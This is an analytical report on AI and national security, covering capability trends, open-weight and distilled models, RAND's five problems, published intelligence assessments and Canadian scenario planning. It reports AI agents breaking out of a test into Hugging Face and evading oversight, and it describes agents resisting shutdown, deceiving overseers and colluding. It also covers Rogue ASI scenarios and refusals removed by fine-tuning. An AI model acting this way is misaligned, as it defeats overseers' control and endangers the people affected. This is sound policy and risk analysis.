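# National security risks of rapidly advancing, weakly constrained AI capabilities

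## How AI could threaten a state, and how such threats are studied

In its narrow sense, national security is the defence of a state against armed attack. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) also use the term to cover sabotage, economic weakness and the loss of political authority, because many of the harms they consider would not begin with an armed attack. An AI system could help an enemy choose targets, or help saboteurs shut down a power grid. A state could also lose ground without being attacked, if its industries came to depend on a rival's software or its citizens stopped accepting its authority. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, similarly sorts the risks of Chinese AI into kinetic (military force, cyberattack, biological weapons), cognitive (surveillance, propaganda, espionage)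 and economic-technological.

The common worry is that AI gains capability faster than anyone can limit it. AI is weakly constrained when neither law, nor the developer's safeguards, nor any reliable technical control effectively limits how people develop, release or use it. Capability is a separate matter, since a very powerful model in a well-guarded laboratory may be strongly constrained, while a mediocre one that anyone can download is not. Constraints can also be stronger against some harms than others. According to Remler, Chinese rules require developers to register public AI products, pass a security assessment and make their systems reflect "socialist core values", but he finds the same developers lax about requests for help with hacking.

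### What AI can do in late 2026

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. As of late 2026, they work as agents. A user sets a goal, and the model makes a plan, writes and runs code, and operates other software, often for hours with little supervision.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of the extent of this. It measures or estimates how long a skilled person takes to do each of a set of tasks, most of them in software. It then runs a model on the tasks and calculates the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best public models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new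 and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's original estimate was a doubling every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In the January 2026 version of the test, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than ten per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal proportional gains in time horizon also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian,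 2026) found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so a jump from three minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

Ordinary work is messier than a test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's real one and 41 times Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on everyday tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. These results are less reassuring for security than they sound, because an attacker can pick tasks with a checkable answer (the break-in works or it doesn't) and can often tolerate many failures.

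Forecasts extend well beyond present models to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at most or all cognitive tasks. On 19 November 2026 Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported for the defence news site Defense One that experts think it may arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI. Whether this feedback loop would keep accelerating is disputed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, a post of 12 November, divides it into three links: better models supply more research labour, that labour adds to the total research effort, and that effort yields better models. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he used to, and expects AI to take over AI research sooner. He is more doubtful about the second, because experiments need computing power as well as labour, and a shortage of computing power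 could slow progress. Research has already roughly doubled in speed without hitting that limit, which rules out the strongest form of the objection but not a later shortage. Davidson calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

### How limits fail

Limits on AI can fail because rules are missing or voluntary, because a developer gives the model away, because someone copies or steals it, or because competing developers have an incentive to rush.

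Where no law requires outside oversight of a frontier developer, that oversight depends on what the developer will allow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an unusually open example. Anthropic, a leading AI company, gave METR extensive access to judge how far AI was accelerating the company's research. The terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose where the redactions mattered. But a government that relied on the published version would have to take much of the reasoning on trust, even though its security depends directly on whether AI research is about to accelerate out of control.

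Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's weights, which are the numbers it acquires in training. Once the model is released, its developer cannot monitor its use or take it back, and a little extra training can remove its built-in refusals at minimal cost. Remler counts at least seven Chinese developers that release formidable systems this way (his summary lists Baidu among them where the body of the study has ByteDance). One of the seven, Zhipu, released GLM-5 in February 2026. This model has 744 billion parameters and scored just behind the American models GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on popular coding tests. Some of these models are permissive even before anyone modifies them. DeepSeek-R1, from another of the seven, refuses harmful requests about hacking at less than half the rate of GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.5.

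How much this matters depends on whether one compares countries or looks at what a model can do. Remler's evidence from the spring of 2026 shows that Chinese models were behind. On a standard test of hacking skill, they completed common, straightforward tasks but needed human guidance for complex attacks. Remler still argues for judging them in absolute terms, and his argument is strong for open-weight models, because a model that trails the frontier by some months will pass any fixed danger threshold some months late, and after that anyone can keep a copy. He also claims that the gravest risks come from the Chinese Communist Party's hold over Chinese companies. That claim bears on espionage and dependence but not on criminal misuse, since a criminal who downloads a permissive model gets the same help whichever country it comes from.

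Even if a developer keeps its model's weights secret, others can copy much of what the model can do through distillation, which means sending it a large number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Companies also routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. On 8 September 2026 the NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, joined the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in an advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (another name for Zhipu). It alleges that these companies have sent millions of requests to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that Moonshot alone has drawn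 on 18 American models. To avoid detection, they allegedly spread the requests over many accounts and resellers, including grey-market proxies known in the trade as "transfer stations" (Caixin Global, 2026).

The agencies are accusing companies from a rival power, and American developers have a commercial interest in the accusation. The developers' own figures are consistent with it. Just Security reports that in February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese laboratories. The role of the Chinese state is less clear. CyberScoop describes the practice as tacitly encouraged by Beijing but not directed by it, while Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports the agencies' view that the government was "likely" aware of it.

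Distillation weakens constraints on AI in two ways. It lets a developer close a capability gap without the computing power that American export controls are meant to deny it, and the copied model may lack the original's safeguards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, raised a version of the second point in April 2026, in a warning covered by Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). However, he was referring to safeguards that keep a model's answers politively neutral and truthful, not those that stop it from helping with weapons. Remedies are limited. The agencies recommended better detection, changes to how models respond to suspicious requests, and intelligence sharing. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that American companies lobby instead of suing because neither country's law offers them a clear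 remedy. Stealing a model's weights would go further than distillation, since the thief would have the whole model at once.

Competition leaves less time to check models. GLM-5 was the first in a series of releases around Lunar New Year 2026, in which Moonshot, ByteDance and Alibaba all released upgraded systems within weeks. In March an open-source agent program called OpenClaw spread to millions of Chinese users, and according to Remler, every major Chinese technology company launched its own version within days. Official testing was slower, and by June the US Department of Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models, after delays of weeks or months. Remler does not document any company skipping a safety test to release sooner, so the claim that speed led to carelessness is an inference, though a natural one.

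A company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, which helps explain why some of the calls for binding limits come from the companies themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. It would also require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated earlier in Congress was milder. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that the draft would let the government stop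 a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, and that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that laboratories agree among themselves on how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards at each stage. By early December 2026, Congress had adopted none of these limits and the laboratories had reached no such agreement.

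### Five pathways to harm

A pathway is a chain of steps by which an AI capability harms a state. The most widely used list of pathways comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation with long ties to the Defense Department. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published it in a paper in February 2025, and Mitre presented it to a Senate subcommittee the following month. In his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), he asked what the government would do if a company announced a model that could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top one per cent of humans, "at the touch of a button".

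The list concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds human ability at most or all cognitive tasks. Mitre's wording is looser: human-level or better "across a wide variety of cognitive tasks". On that reading some of the problems could arrive well before AI equals people at everything. They are:

1. Decisive new weapons, which Mitre calls "wonder weapons". Example: a first cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot hit back in kind.
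2. Shifts in the balance of power as armed forces and economies take up AI at different speeds. Example: AI makes hidden forces easier to find, and a state that relied on concealment loses its protection.
3. Weapons of mass destruction in the hands of non-experts. Example: a "malicious mentor" talks an amateur through the steps of making a dangerous weapon.
4. AI agents that act on their own. Example: a system skilled at programming escapes the computers that hold it and resists attempts to turn it off.
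5. Instability. Example: a state strikes early because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that a rival is about to gain an unbeatable lead.

Some of these problems are more immediate than others. In a June 2026 statement published by the NSA, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that AI is rapidly transforming cyber risk. The second problem may already have begun. Remler cites reports that Claude models assisted American targeting in Iran in 2026, where more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours. Mitre draws on the history of military innovation, in which states that adopted a technology well have tended to gain more than the state that invented it. If that holds for AI, a first-mover advantage (a lasting lead for whoever reaches a capability first) matters less than talk of a race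 implies. Mitre also cautions that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is a long way from building one. There has been a small real case of agents acting on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face, and METR investigated the incident the next month.

These problems are hard because a remedy for one can worsen another. A government that fears a rival will build a decisive weapon has reason to build one first. But rushing leaves less time to find out whether the AI stays under control, and it gives a rival who notices reason to rush too, or to attack while it still can. If the government goes slowly to build controllable systems, a less careful state may build the weapon first. Releasing models openly helps a country's firms and armed forces adopt AI quickly, but it also gives the models to people who want to make malware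 or a pathogen.

Secrecy keeps dangerous knowledge from those people, but it also leaves rivals guessing, and Mitre warns that states may act on perceived capabilities as readily as on actual ones. The redactions in METR's assessment are a small example. Anthropic said they removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anyone worried about a race should welcome that, but the redactions also left governments less able to tell how close a runaway loop might be. Some measures avoid this kind of trade-off. Repairing the software that hospitals and power companies run on reduces the danger from both cyberweapons and escaped agents, with little obvious downside for anything else on the list.

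### Studying events that have not happened

Most of these pathways, such as AI starting a war, have no historical record from which to calculate how often they occur. Researchers therefore study hypothetical cases, and they use several methods to keep those cases rigorous.

Scenario analysis works out the consequences of several possible futures without first deciding which is most likely. Analysts list the uncertainties about the coming years, pick those that would change the outcome most, give each two or three possible values, and combine the values into futures. Suppose the two that matter are whether AI keeps improving at its 2026 pace and whether the best models have open weights. That makes four futures, and in the one with fast progress and open weights, the police must assume that any criminal can run last year's frontier model at home. Ten yes-or-no questions would give 1,024 futures,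 so analysts discard the combinations that contradict themselves and write up a handful. They then try out policies in each. The main use of the exercise is often to find a few no-regret actions, which are measures worth taking whichever future comes about.

A tabletop exercise puts people into one such future, where they play officials responding to an invented crisis while a facilitator guides the discussion. It can reveal problems that emerge only when experienced people have to make decisions. For example, two agencies may each assume that the other has the authority to shut down a data centre, or nobody may know whom to call in Beijing. In his spoken testimony, Mitre asked for this kind of preparation, with plans made in advance for a loss of control or a Chinese technological surprise. In his view, government needs the practice all the more because it isn't developing the technology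 itself.

RAND has built a standard tabletop exercise for this purpose, the *"Day After" AGI Games*, which have run hundreds of times for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. Each game lasts two hours and seats ten to 16 participants. It has two turns, each a round of events and decisions. A facilitator leads the discussion and notetakers record it. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months ahead, close enough that players can reason from the agencies, laws and rivalries they know. Because the game is short, busy officials will attend, but each group makes only a couple of rounds of decisions and has little time to gather facts or change its mind.

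In backcasting, analysts start with an outcome, such as a week in which AI agents have brought down a country's payment system, and work backward to the present, asking what must have happened before each step. Each step is a point where somebody could have intervened. The method is good at finding measures that nobody would think of by looking forward. It does not show how likely the outcome was, because the analysts assumed it at the start.

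Intelligence agencies express probability in fixed phrases, known as estimative language. In the American scale, set by Intelligence Community Directive 203, "likely" means a chance of 55 to 80 per cent and "almost certainly" means 95 to 99 per cent. The British scale puts "likely" at about 55 to 75 per cent and adds "realistic possibility" for about 40 to 50 per cent. The American directive also requires analysts to distinguish likelihood from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence. An analyst might judge an event likely but have low confidence in that judgement because it rests on a single doubtful report.

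Much writing about AI and security uses neither scale. Mitre introduces his problems with "might" and "could" and calls the emergence of AGI "plausible". Calling something plausible means that it could happen given what is known, which is a weaker claim than any probability. A reader who takes "could" to mean "likely" is therefore assuming a probability that the writer didn't give. If the agencies behind the distillation advisory used "likely" in its official sense when they described the Chinese government's awareness, they were giving a numerical probability, with at least a one in five chance that they were wrong.

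The distinction matters most for long pathways. Suppose that harm requires five steps, and that each has a 70 per cent chance, or is "likely" on the American scale, once the one before it has happened. The chance of all five is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 per cent, which is "very unlikely" on the same scale.

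## What national intelligence agencies have said in their published assessments

Several intelligence agencies publish assessments of the threats they consider most serious, usually once a year. Their analysts see secret evidence that outside researchers lack and have rules for expressing probability. Their published assessments of AI are short, though, and readers disagree about how much to infer from them.

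### The American assessment of March 2026

American law requires an annual report on worldwide threats. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), a group of 18 agencies that includes the CIA and the NSA, released its latest *Annual Threat Assessment* on 18 March 2026. About one of its 30-odd pages covers AI. The agencies' top concerns for American territory are organised crime, drugs, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction. A later chapter on technology covers AI and quantum computing.

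Most of that page is about competition. The agencies believe that leadership in AI gives the United States a first-mover advantage, and that other powers' progress is challenging it. They call China the most capable competitor and write that it aims to take the lead by 2030. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, sees a structural shift in how American officials think about national power, because they now treat AI, quantum computing and advanced chips as its main components.

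The agencies say less about what AI can do. They say it has already influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent wars, and that it could also help design weapons, affect both hacking and the defence against it, and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. They present these as capabilities for anyone who has AI, including the United States, before adding that such uses carry risks.

The agencies address human control in two sentences of the AI section. Near the start, they write that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". After listing military and intelligence uses, they call for "careful human engineering to appropriately mitigate risk of AI autonomy" before anyone deploys these systems widely. Both sentences are advice, and the agencies do not describe what a loss of control would look like, which systems might cause it or how probable it is.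 They never use "likely", "probably" or "almost certainly" in the AI section, although they use these phrases freely elsewhere, for example when they write that foreign hackers and ransomware groups will almost certainly continue their attacks.

The advice on control also fits two different worries. In a briefing for a parliamentary debate in January 2026, the House of Lords Library, which does research for the upper house of the British Parliament, explained the usual distinction between passive and active loss of control. Loss of control is passive when people stop supervising a system properly, perhaps because it works too fast to follow or they trust it too much. It is active when the system itself undermines supervision, for instance by deceiving the people in charge. The American sentence about autonomy comes straight after a list of military and intelligence uses, so it more naturally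 refers to passive loss of control, but the wording doesn't rule out the active kind.

Gabbard (2026), who presented the assessment to a Senate committee as director of national intelligence, went further in her prepared statement, referring to machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". This is much closer to active loss of control, though she gave no example. She also said that AI would "likely" accelerate cyber threats, and cited an August 2025 extortion operation in which hackers used an AI tool against government, health and emergency services and religious institutions.

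The written assessment's cyber chapter includes none of this and does not mention AI. In it, the agencies note that ransomware groups are moving to faster, high-volume attacks. In the chapter on weapons of mass destruction, they name bioinformatics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and genome editing as advances that could produce new biological threats, but not AI. They also do not mention open-weight models, distillation, AGI or superintelligence.

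Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) finds AI far more prominent in the 2026 assessment than in those of 2024 or 2025. But in 2024 the agencies had warned that authoritarian governments might use AI to produce fake content and to monitor and coerce their own populations, and senior officials had told Congress about AI in election interference and Russian influence operations. Neither the 2026 report nor the hearing meaningfully addressed these uses.

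### The missing Homeland Security update

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) publishes a separate assessment of threats inside the United States. Its latest public edition, from October 2024, covers 2025. The department had not issued a newer one by mid-March 2026, according to The Independent's *DHS hasn't published a threat report since Trump took office* (2026), and in September the journalist Ken Klippenstein still cited the 2025 edition as the most recent.

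The DHS edition is older than the national assessment but covers more kinds of AI misuse. *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (Klippenstein, 2026) counts five: disinformation and election interference; hacking and financial crime; extremist recruitment; the spread of chemical and biological knowledge; and attacks on AI itself, by breaking its safety controls or poisoning its training data. ASIS International, an association of security managers, reported that the department also thought AI could make hostile states' operations faster and more effective.

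DHS predicted that hackers in 2025 would use generative AI to "incrementally enhance" their malware, their search for weaknesses and their methods of tricking people, according to a passage quoted by the technology news site MeriTalk. In September 2025, attackers used AI agents against about 30 targets. The cybersecurity training organisation SANS Institute describes the campaign as a shift "from assistance to agency", because the agents themselves carried out attacks that people had previously carried out with AI's help. The campaign shows that the most capable attackers moved faster than "incrementally" suggests, though one campaign isn't enough to show that the forecast was wrong for hackers in general.

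Klippenstein, in *Leaked Doc*, describes a draft of the 2026 edition as mainly about domestic terrorism, with cyber threats and technology theft among many other concerns. He does not mention AI, but he was writing about the draft's political priorities and may have left out any mention of AI in it.

### Canada's risk inventory of 2023

Almost three years earlier, Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat had tried to cover the whole subject in a two-page inventory of AI risks. The secretariat, part of the Privy Council Office that serves the prime minister and cabinet, wrote the inventory in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its staff consulted academics, companies and partners in the Five Eyes alliance. The Government of Canada (2024) released the document through a public inquiry into foreign interference.

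The inventory's first page covers risks that the technology poses even if nobody intends harm. Developers do not fully understand how their systems work, nobody can yet test the systems reliably, and a few firms control the underlying models. Society may therefore come to depend on brittle systems. The second page covers deliberate misuse for five purposes: making and spreading weapons, targeting and watching people, strengthening armed forces, attacking computer networks, and spreading disinformation and deepfakes.

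The staff graded their claims by their choice of words, without attaching numbers:

| Wording | Judgement |
|---|---|
| "almost certainly" | Threat actors such as states, extremists or criminals will use AI for the five purposes |
| "likely" | AI will enable new lethal autonomous weapons, speed up battlefield decisions and add to the volume of cyber threats |
| "could" | The added cyber threats overwhelm current approaches to security |
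| "may not" | AI tools get an attacker past every barrier to a chemical or biological weapon |
| "uncertain" | Whether AI will help cyber attackers or defenders more |

How confident these phrases sound depends partly on how much each claim asserts. "Almost certainly" is attached to a modest claim, which would be true if only a few criminals or one hostile state tried AI for a given purpose. A minister can't use it to estimate how much damage to expect. The "may not" claim is weaker still, because it would be true whether AI removed nine of the ten obstacles to a biological weapon or none of them.

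Later events have most clearly supported the judgement on hacking. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. That figure measures violations at one company, not successful attacks, but the campaign of September 2025 and the extortion case that Gabbard cited were real operations. Defense One reported that China ran the extortion, but Gabbard named no country in her written statement. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's own account of recent wars, AI has also sped up battlefield decisions, as forecast.

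The record on disinformation is mixed. States do use AI for it, as British and American officials have both said. The Canadian staff also thought that AI might make such campaigns reach more people and influence them more. However, evidence that a state used an AI tool doesn't show that the tool changed anyone's mind.

The staff also predicted that governments would keep falling behind AI development. Around the start of 2026, the House of Lords Library noted that Britain still had no AI-specific law, despite promises dating from 2024. The Canadian claim that people can overcome the limits AI providers set has also held up, most obviously for open-weight models.

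None of these events shows whether AI can help an amateur overcome the remaining barriers to a biological weapon. It is also unclear whether AI helps cyber attackers or defenders more, since both now use the same models.

### Autonomous AI as a threat in itself

The Canadian analysts worried about autonomous systems in a military setting, where an unpredictable weapon might cause an accident or escalate a conflict by mistake. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, raised a broader concern in his annual speech on 16 October 2025. He said that terrorists already use AI for propaganda and to scout targets, and that states use it to manipulate elections and sharpen cyberattacks, according to Insurance Journal (2025). He then described a separate, future risk from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control".

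McCallum hedged this by saying he was not predicting a film plot and calling himself a technological optimist. He added that AI might never "mean" harm, but "it would be reckless to ignore the potential for it to cause ...". He gave no probability or date, but said that MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the government's AI Security Institute ought to be thinking about the problem already. An agency can reasonably prepare for a danger it considers improbable, so the speech is better evidence of what MI5 is planning for than of how likely it thinks the danger is.

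The House of Lords Library put the speech in context for peers before they debated it. Experts agreed at the time that AI systems could not yet undermine human control, but disagreed about when, or whether, they would be able to. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute had found that some of the necessary capabilities were improving. The briefing predates July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in fell far short of a lasting loss of control, but the agents did evade human oversight in the ordinary sense of the words, which McCallum had called the "next frontier" nine months earlier.

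Other intelligence services have mostly discussed how people and states use AI. The American Defense Intelligence Agency, as quoted in beSpacific's *2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment*, listed AI among the technologies rapidly changing the nature of conflict, alongside biotechnology, quantum science and uncrewed systems. Australia's agencies joined the Five Eyes warning of 22 June 2026. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026) reported that the warning concerned AI-powered attacks on governments and businesses. The European Union's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, who represents a political body rather than an intelligence service, said in March 2026 that AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level". She was referring to the manipulation of public opinion, which American officials left out the next day.

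### Whether AI only multiplies existing threats

Klippenstein draws a reassuring conclusion from the American documents. He agrees with the agencies that AI "simply magnifies threats that are already there". In his view, disinformation is propaganda in greater quantity, AI-assisted fraud is still fraud, and officials were already worrying about biological terrorism in the 1990s. He also cites a RAND study of catastrophic risk, which describes AI as adding chaos to humanity's existing problems.

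Klippenstein's argument is partly about motives. AI companies gain attention, and perhaps favourable regulation, from frightening claims about their products. Prominent critics of those claims, such as the researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, promote open-weight models and so have interests of their own. Intelligence agencies also tend to exaggerate threats, so Klippenstein thinks it significant that even they do not predict human extinction, superintelligence or a machine uprising. Some academics share his impatience with such predictions. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, compares hopes and fears about AGI to religious beliefs about the end of the world.

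Klippenstein's reading fits most of the misuse that agencies have documented so far, but it fits the text of the 2026 assessment less well. He quotes three passages and calls them the "sum total" of what the agencies have to say about AI's dangers. He omits the lines on targeting, weapons design and hacking, which would have supported him, since all three existed before AI. Two of the three passages he quotes are about keeping control of the machines and limiting AI autonomy, and machines acting outside human control are hard to describe as a greater quantity of an old threat.

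The Government of Canada's analysts called the risks of AI inherent and wrote that hostile actors compound them. On that view, AI would endanger even a country with no enemies, for instance if a system that its hospitals and banks relied on failed.

Even where AI only multiplies an existing threat, the size of the increase matters. The same analysts warned that specialised tools might give non-state groups capabilities that only states used to have. Sabotage of a power grid is an old danger, and governments have managed it partly because few organisations could carry it out and most of those had something to lose by trying. If thousands of people could do it, deterrence would no longer work in the same way. Klippenstein may therefore be right that AI only multiplies existing threats, but wrong to find this reassuring.

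### What silence in a public report can show

Much of Klippenstein's case rests on what the agencies left out, but an unclassified annual report is a poor place to look for a danger that is new and uncertain and does not come from a foreign government. The U.S. Intelligence Community says it concentrates on the most direct and serious threats, primarily over the next year, and offers policymakers more in a classified setting. Most of the report's chapters cover countries, armed groups and established kinds of weapon. A risk that might come from an American company's own model in three years would not fit easily into any of them.

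Secrecy limits the detail an assessment can publish even on the subjects it covers, so vagueness about an operation does not show that the operation has stopped. A critic in The National Interest (2026) admired the assessment's analysis of cyber threats but complained that it hedges on specific operations that adversaries are conducting now.

Intelligence professionals have also discussed dangers that the annual report omits. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published in the CIA's in-house journal the same month, treats AI as a threat to electronic encryption but leaves open whether AI will defeat it completely. The *Annual Threat Assessment* links that danger only to quantum computers. The journal article does not commit the CIA to any position.

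Annual reporting is also slow relative to AI progress. The agencies used information up to 14 March 2026, so the assessment was current when it came out, but at the pace METR reported in November, AI time horizons grow about tenfold between one annual report and the next. *HR 1736* (2025), a bill that the U.S. House of Representatives has passed, would require DHS to report every year on terrorists' use of generative AI and to analyse the previous calendar year's incidents in each report. Because they would look back at past incidents, these reports would be useful for tracking a growing problem but poorly suited to spotting a new one.

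The more likely agencies are to mention a threat they believe in, the more strongly its omission suggests that they don't believe in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader sees a 20 per cent chance that the agencies privately consider superintelligence a serious danger. Suppose also that the chance of their mentioning it in a public report about the coming year is perhaps 30 per cent if they do and five per cent if they don't. Finding no mention should then lower the reader's estimate from 20 per cent to about 16. For a threat that the agencies would report 95 per cent of the time if they believed in it, such as an enemy preparing an attack, the same omission would lower the estimate from 20 per cent to about one.

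The agencies' silence about a risk is also weaker evidence against it than a denial would be. They state outright that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, but they make no comparable statement that AI will stay under human control or that it cannot help an amateur build a weapon.

The American agencies discussed AI disinformation in 2024 but left it out in 2026. This is one of the few omissions that can be checked against other evidence. Between those years, the head of MI5 said that states were using AI to manipulate elections. Defense One points out that the Trump administration and the Republican Party had spent two years dismantling American efforts against misinformation. Whatever the agencies' reason, the threat had not gone away, so the omission reflected what officials chose to discuss.

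The omissions show which threats the agencies were willing to discuss publicly in March 2026, and they mean that nobody can cite the assessment as official support for warnings about superintelligence. But even a full account of what the agencies privately believe would not settle how dangerous AI is, because they are best at finding out what foreign governments and armed groups intend. Whether the next model can help make a pathogen, or will obey the people running it, is a technical question, and most of the evidence on it comes from testing models.

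## Five futures for 2030: the Canadian government workshop

Tests show what existing models can do, but governments also have to plan for models that nobody has built yet. On 26 March 2025, about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and representatives of AI companies, spent the day in Ottawa doing so. The Privy Council Office, whose intelligence staff had written the 2023 risk inventory, hosted the workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes the futures the group discussed and recommends how governments should respond.

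The organisers wrote the scenarios before the workshop, in a background paper that participants received in advance. Participants could comment on a draft of the report but did not have to endorse it. An appendix after the works cited summarises what they said at the workshop. It quotes them without names because the meeting was under the Chatham House Rule, and it rarely shows how many people held a view. Both authors worked for a CIGI programme that promotes international governance of AI, and they recommend some international cooperation in every scenario.

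### From 30 combinations to five

Cass-Beggs and da Mota built their scenarios from three uncertainties about 2030. One is how capable AI will be, for which they set out five trajectories:

- **Stall:** AI is barely better than it is today.
- **Plateau:** AI improves, then slows at some bottleneck.
- **Fast:** steady progress leaves AI short of AGI but heading towards it.
- **Accelerating:** AI reaches AGI, possibly because it has taken over much of AI research.
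- **Exponential:** many copies of AGI, working in parallel, have already produced superintelligence.

Another uncertainty, simplified to yes or no, is whether people can reliably make AI do what they intend. The last is who has the most advanced AI: many developers, two close rivals, or a single leader that nobody can catch. Five trajectories, two levels of control and three patterns of competition make 30 combinations.

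That is too many for a day's discussion, so the paper uses five scenarios. It concentrates on rapid progress, because that would be harder to handle and governments usually neglect it. It treats the plateau and the fast trajectory as one, since people living through a plateau could not rule out an imminent breakthrough. It skips AGI and goes straight to superintelligence because it expects AGI not to last long. For AI short of AGI, it keeps only the controllable versions, because weaker systems seem easier to control and because people adopt controllable systems more widely, which creates more misuse and more dependence. It includes controllable superintelligence, despite calling it "highly unlikely", because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it.

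| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Human control | Who has the best AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Slightly better than in 2026 | High | Many companies and countries |
| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many tasks, but short of AGI | Mostly high | Many, with uneven adoption |
| Hypercompetition | Superintelligence | High | Two or more rivals |
| Hyperpower | Superintelligence | High | One company or government |
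| Rogue ASI (artificial superintelligence) | Superintelligence | None | No human |

Superintelligence appears in six of the 30 combinations but in three of the five scenarios. Neither fraction is an estimate of how likely superintelligence is, because the cases were chosen for what officials could learn from them.

### Two futures short of AGI

In the AI Stall, the danger comes from the spread of AI. The most advanced models have stopped improving, so any developer can catch up. Competition makes good models cheap, and anyone with a phone can use one. Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect attackers to gain more than defenders in hacking and biological terrorism, because defenders are slow to adopt new tools. They also expect cheap autonomous weapons, which terrorists or one side in a civil conflict could use to target members of one group in a mixed population.

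Participants who discussed the stall repeatedly raised adoption. One said that adoption would "entirely change the national security landscape" even without significant technical progress. Some feared that whole sectors would come to depend on the same few systems, giving an enemy a single point to attack. Others thought that security services might miss the change through inertia. The group also observed that AI could put people out of work and cause unrest while giving angry individuals better tools for doing harm, and that governments usually handle these two problems separately.

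In the Precarious Precipice, AI is more capable and the outlook is much less certain. AI agents finish jobs that would take an expert hours or days, millions of humanoid robots work in factories, and experts disagree about whether progress is slowing down or about to accelerate dramatically. A country that adopts AI too slowly loses economic ground, and with it the means to pay for its defence, but adopting it too quickly may put unreliable agents in charge of air traffic or financial markets. One state might also suddenly learn to find another's mobile nuclear launchers, which would threaten the other state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack (its second-strike capability).

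Participants described AGI in this future as "always one innovation away". They expected that uncertainty to make chips, minerals and energy worth fighting over. They also worried that the public would get nearly all its information through AI and no longer trust any of it, and they listed "autonomous agent collusion" as a new means of attack.

### Gradual displacement of people from decisions

The Precipice also includes the danger of gradual disempowerment, an idea Cass-Beggs and da Mota take from Jan Kulveit and colleagues. Competition pushes organisations to automate one decision after another until people no longer matter much to the economy or to politics. This can happen without an attacker, even if every AI system does what its user wants.

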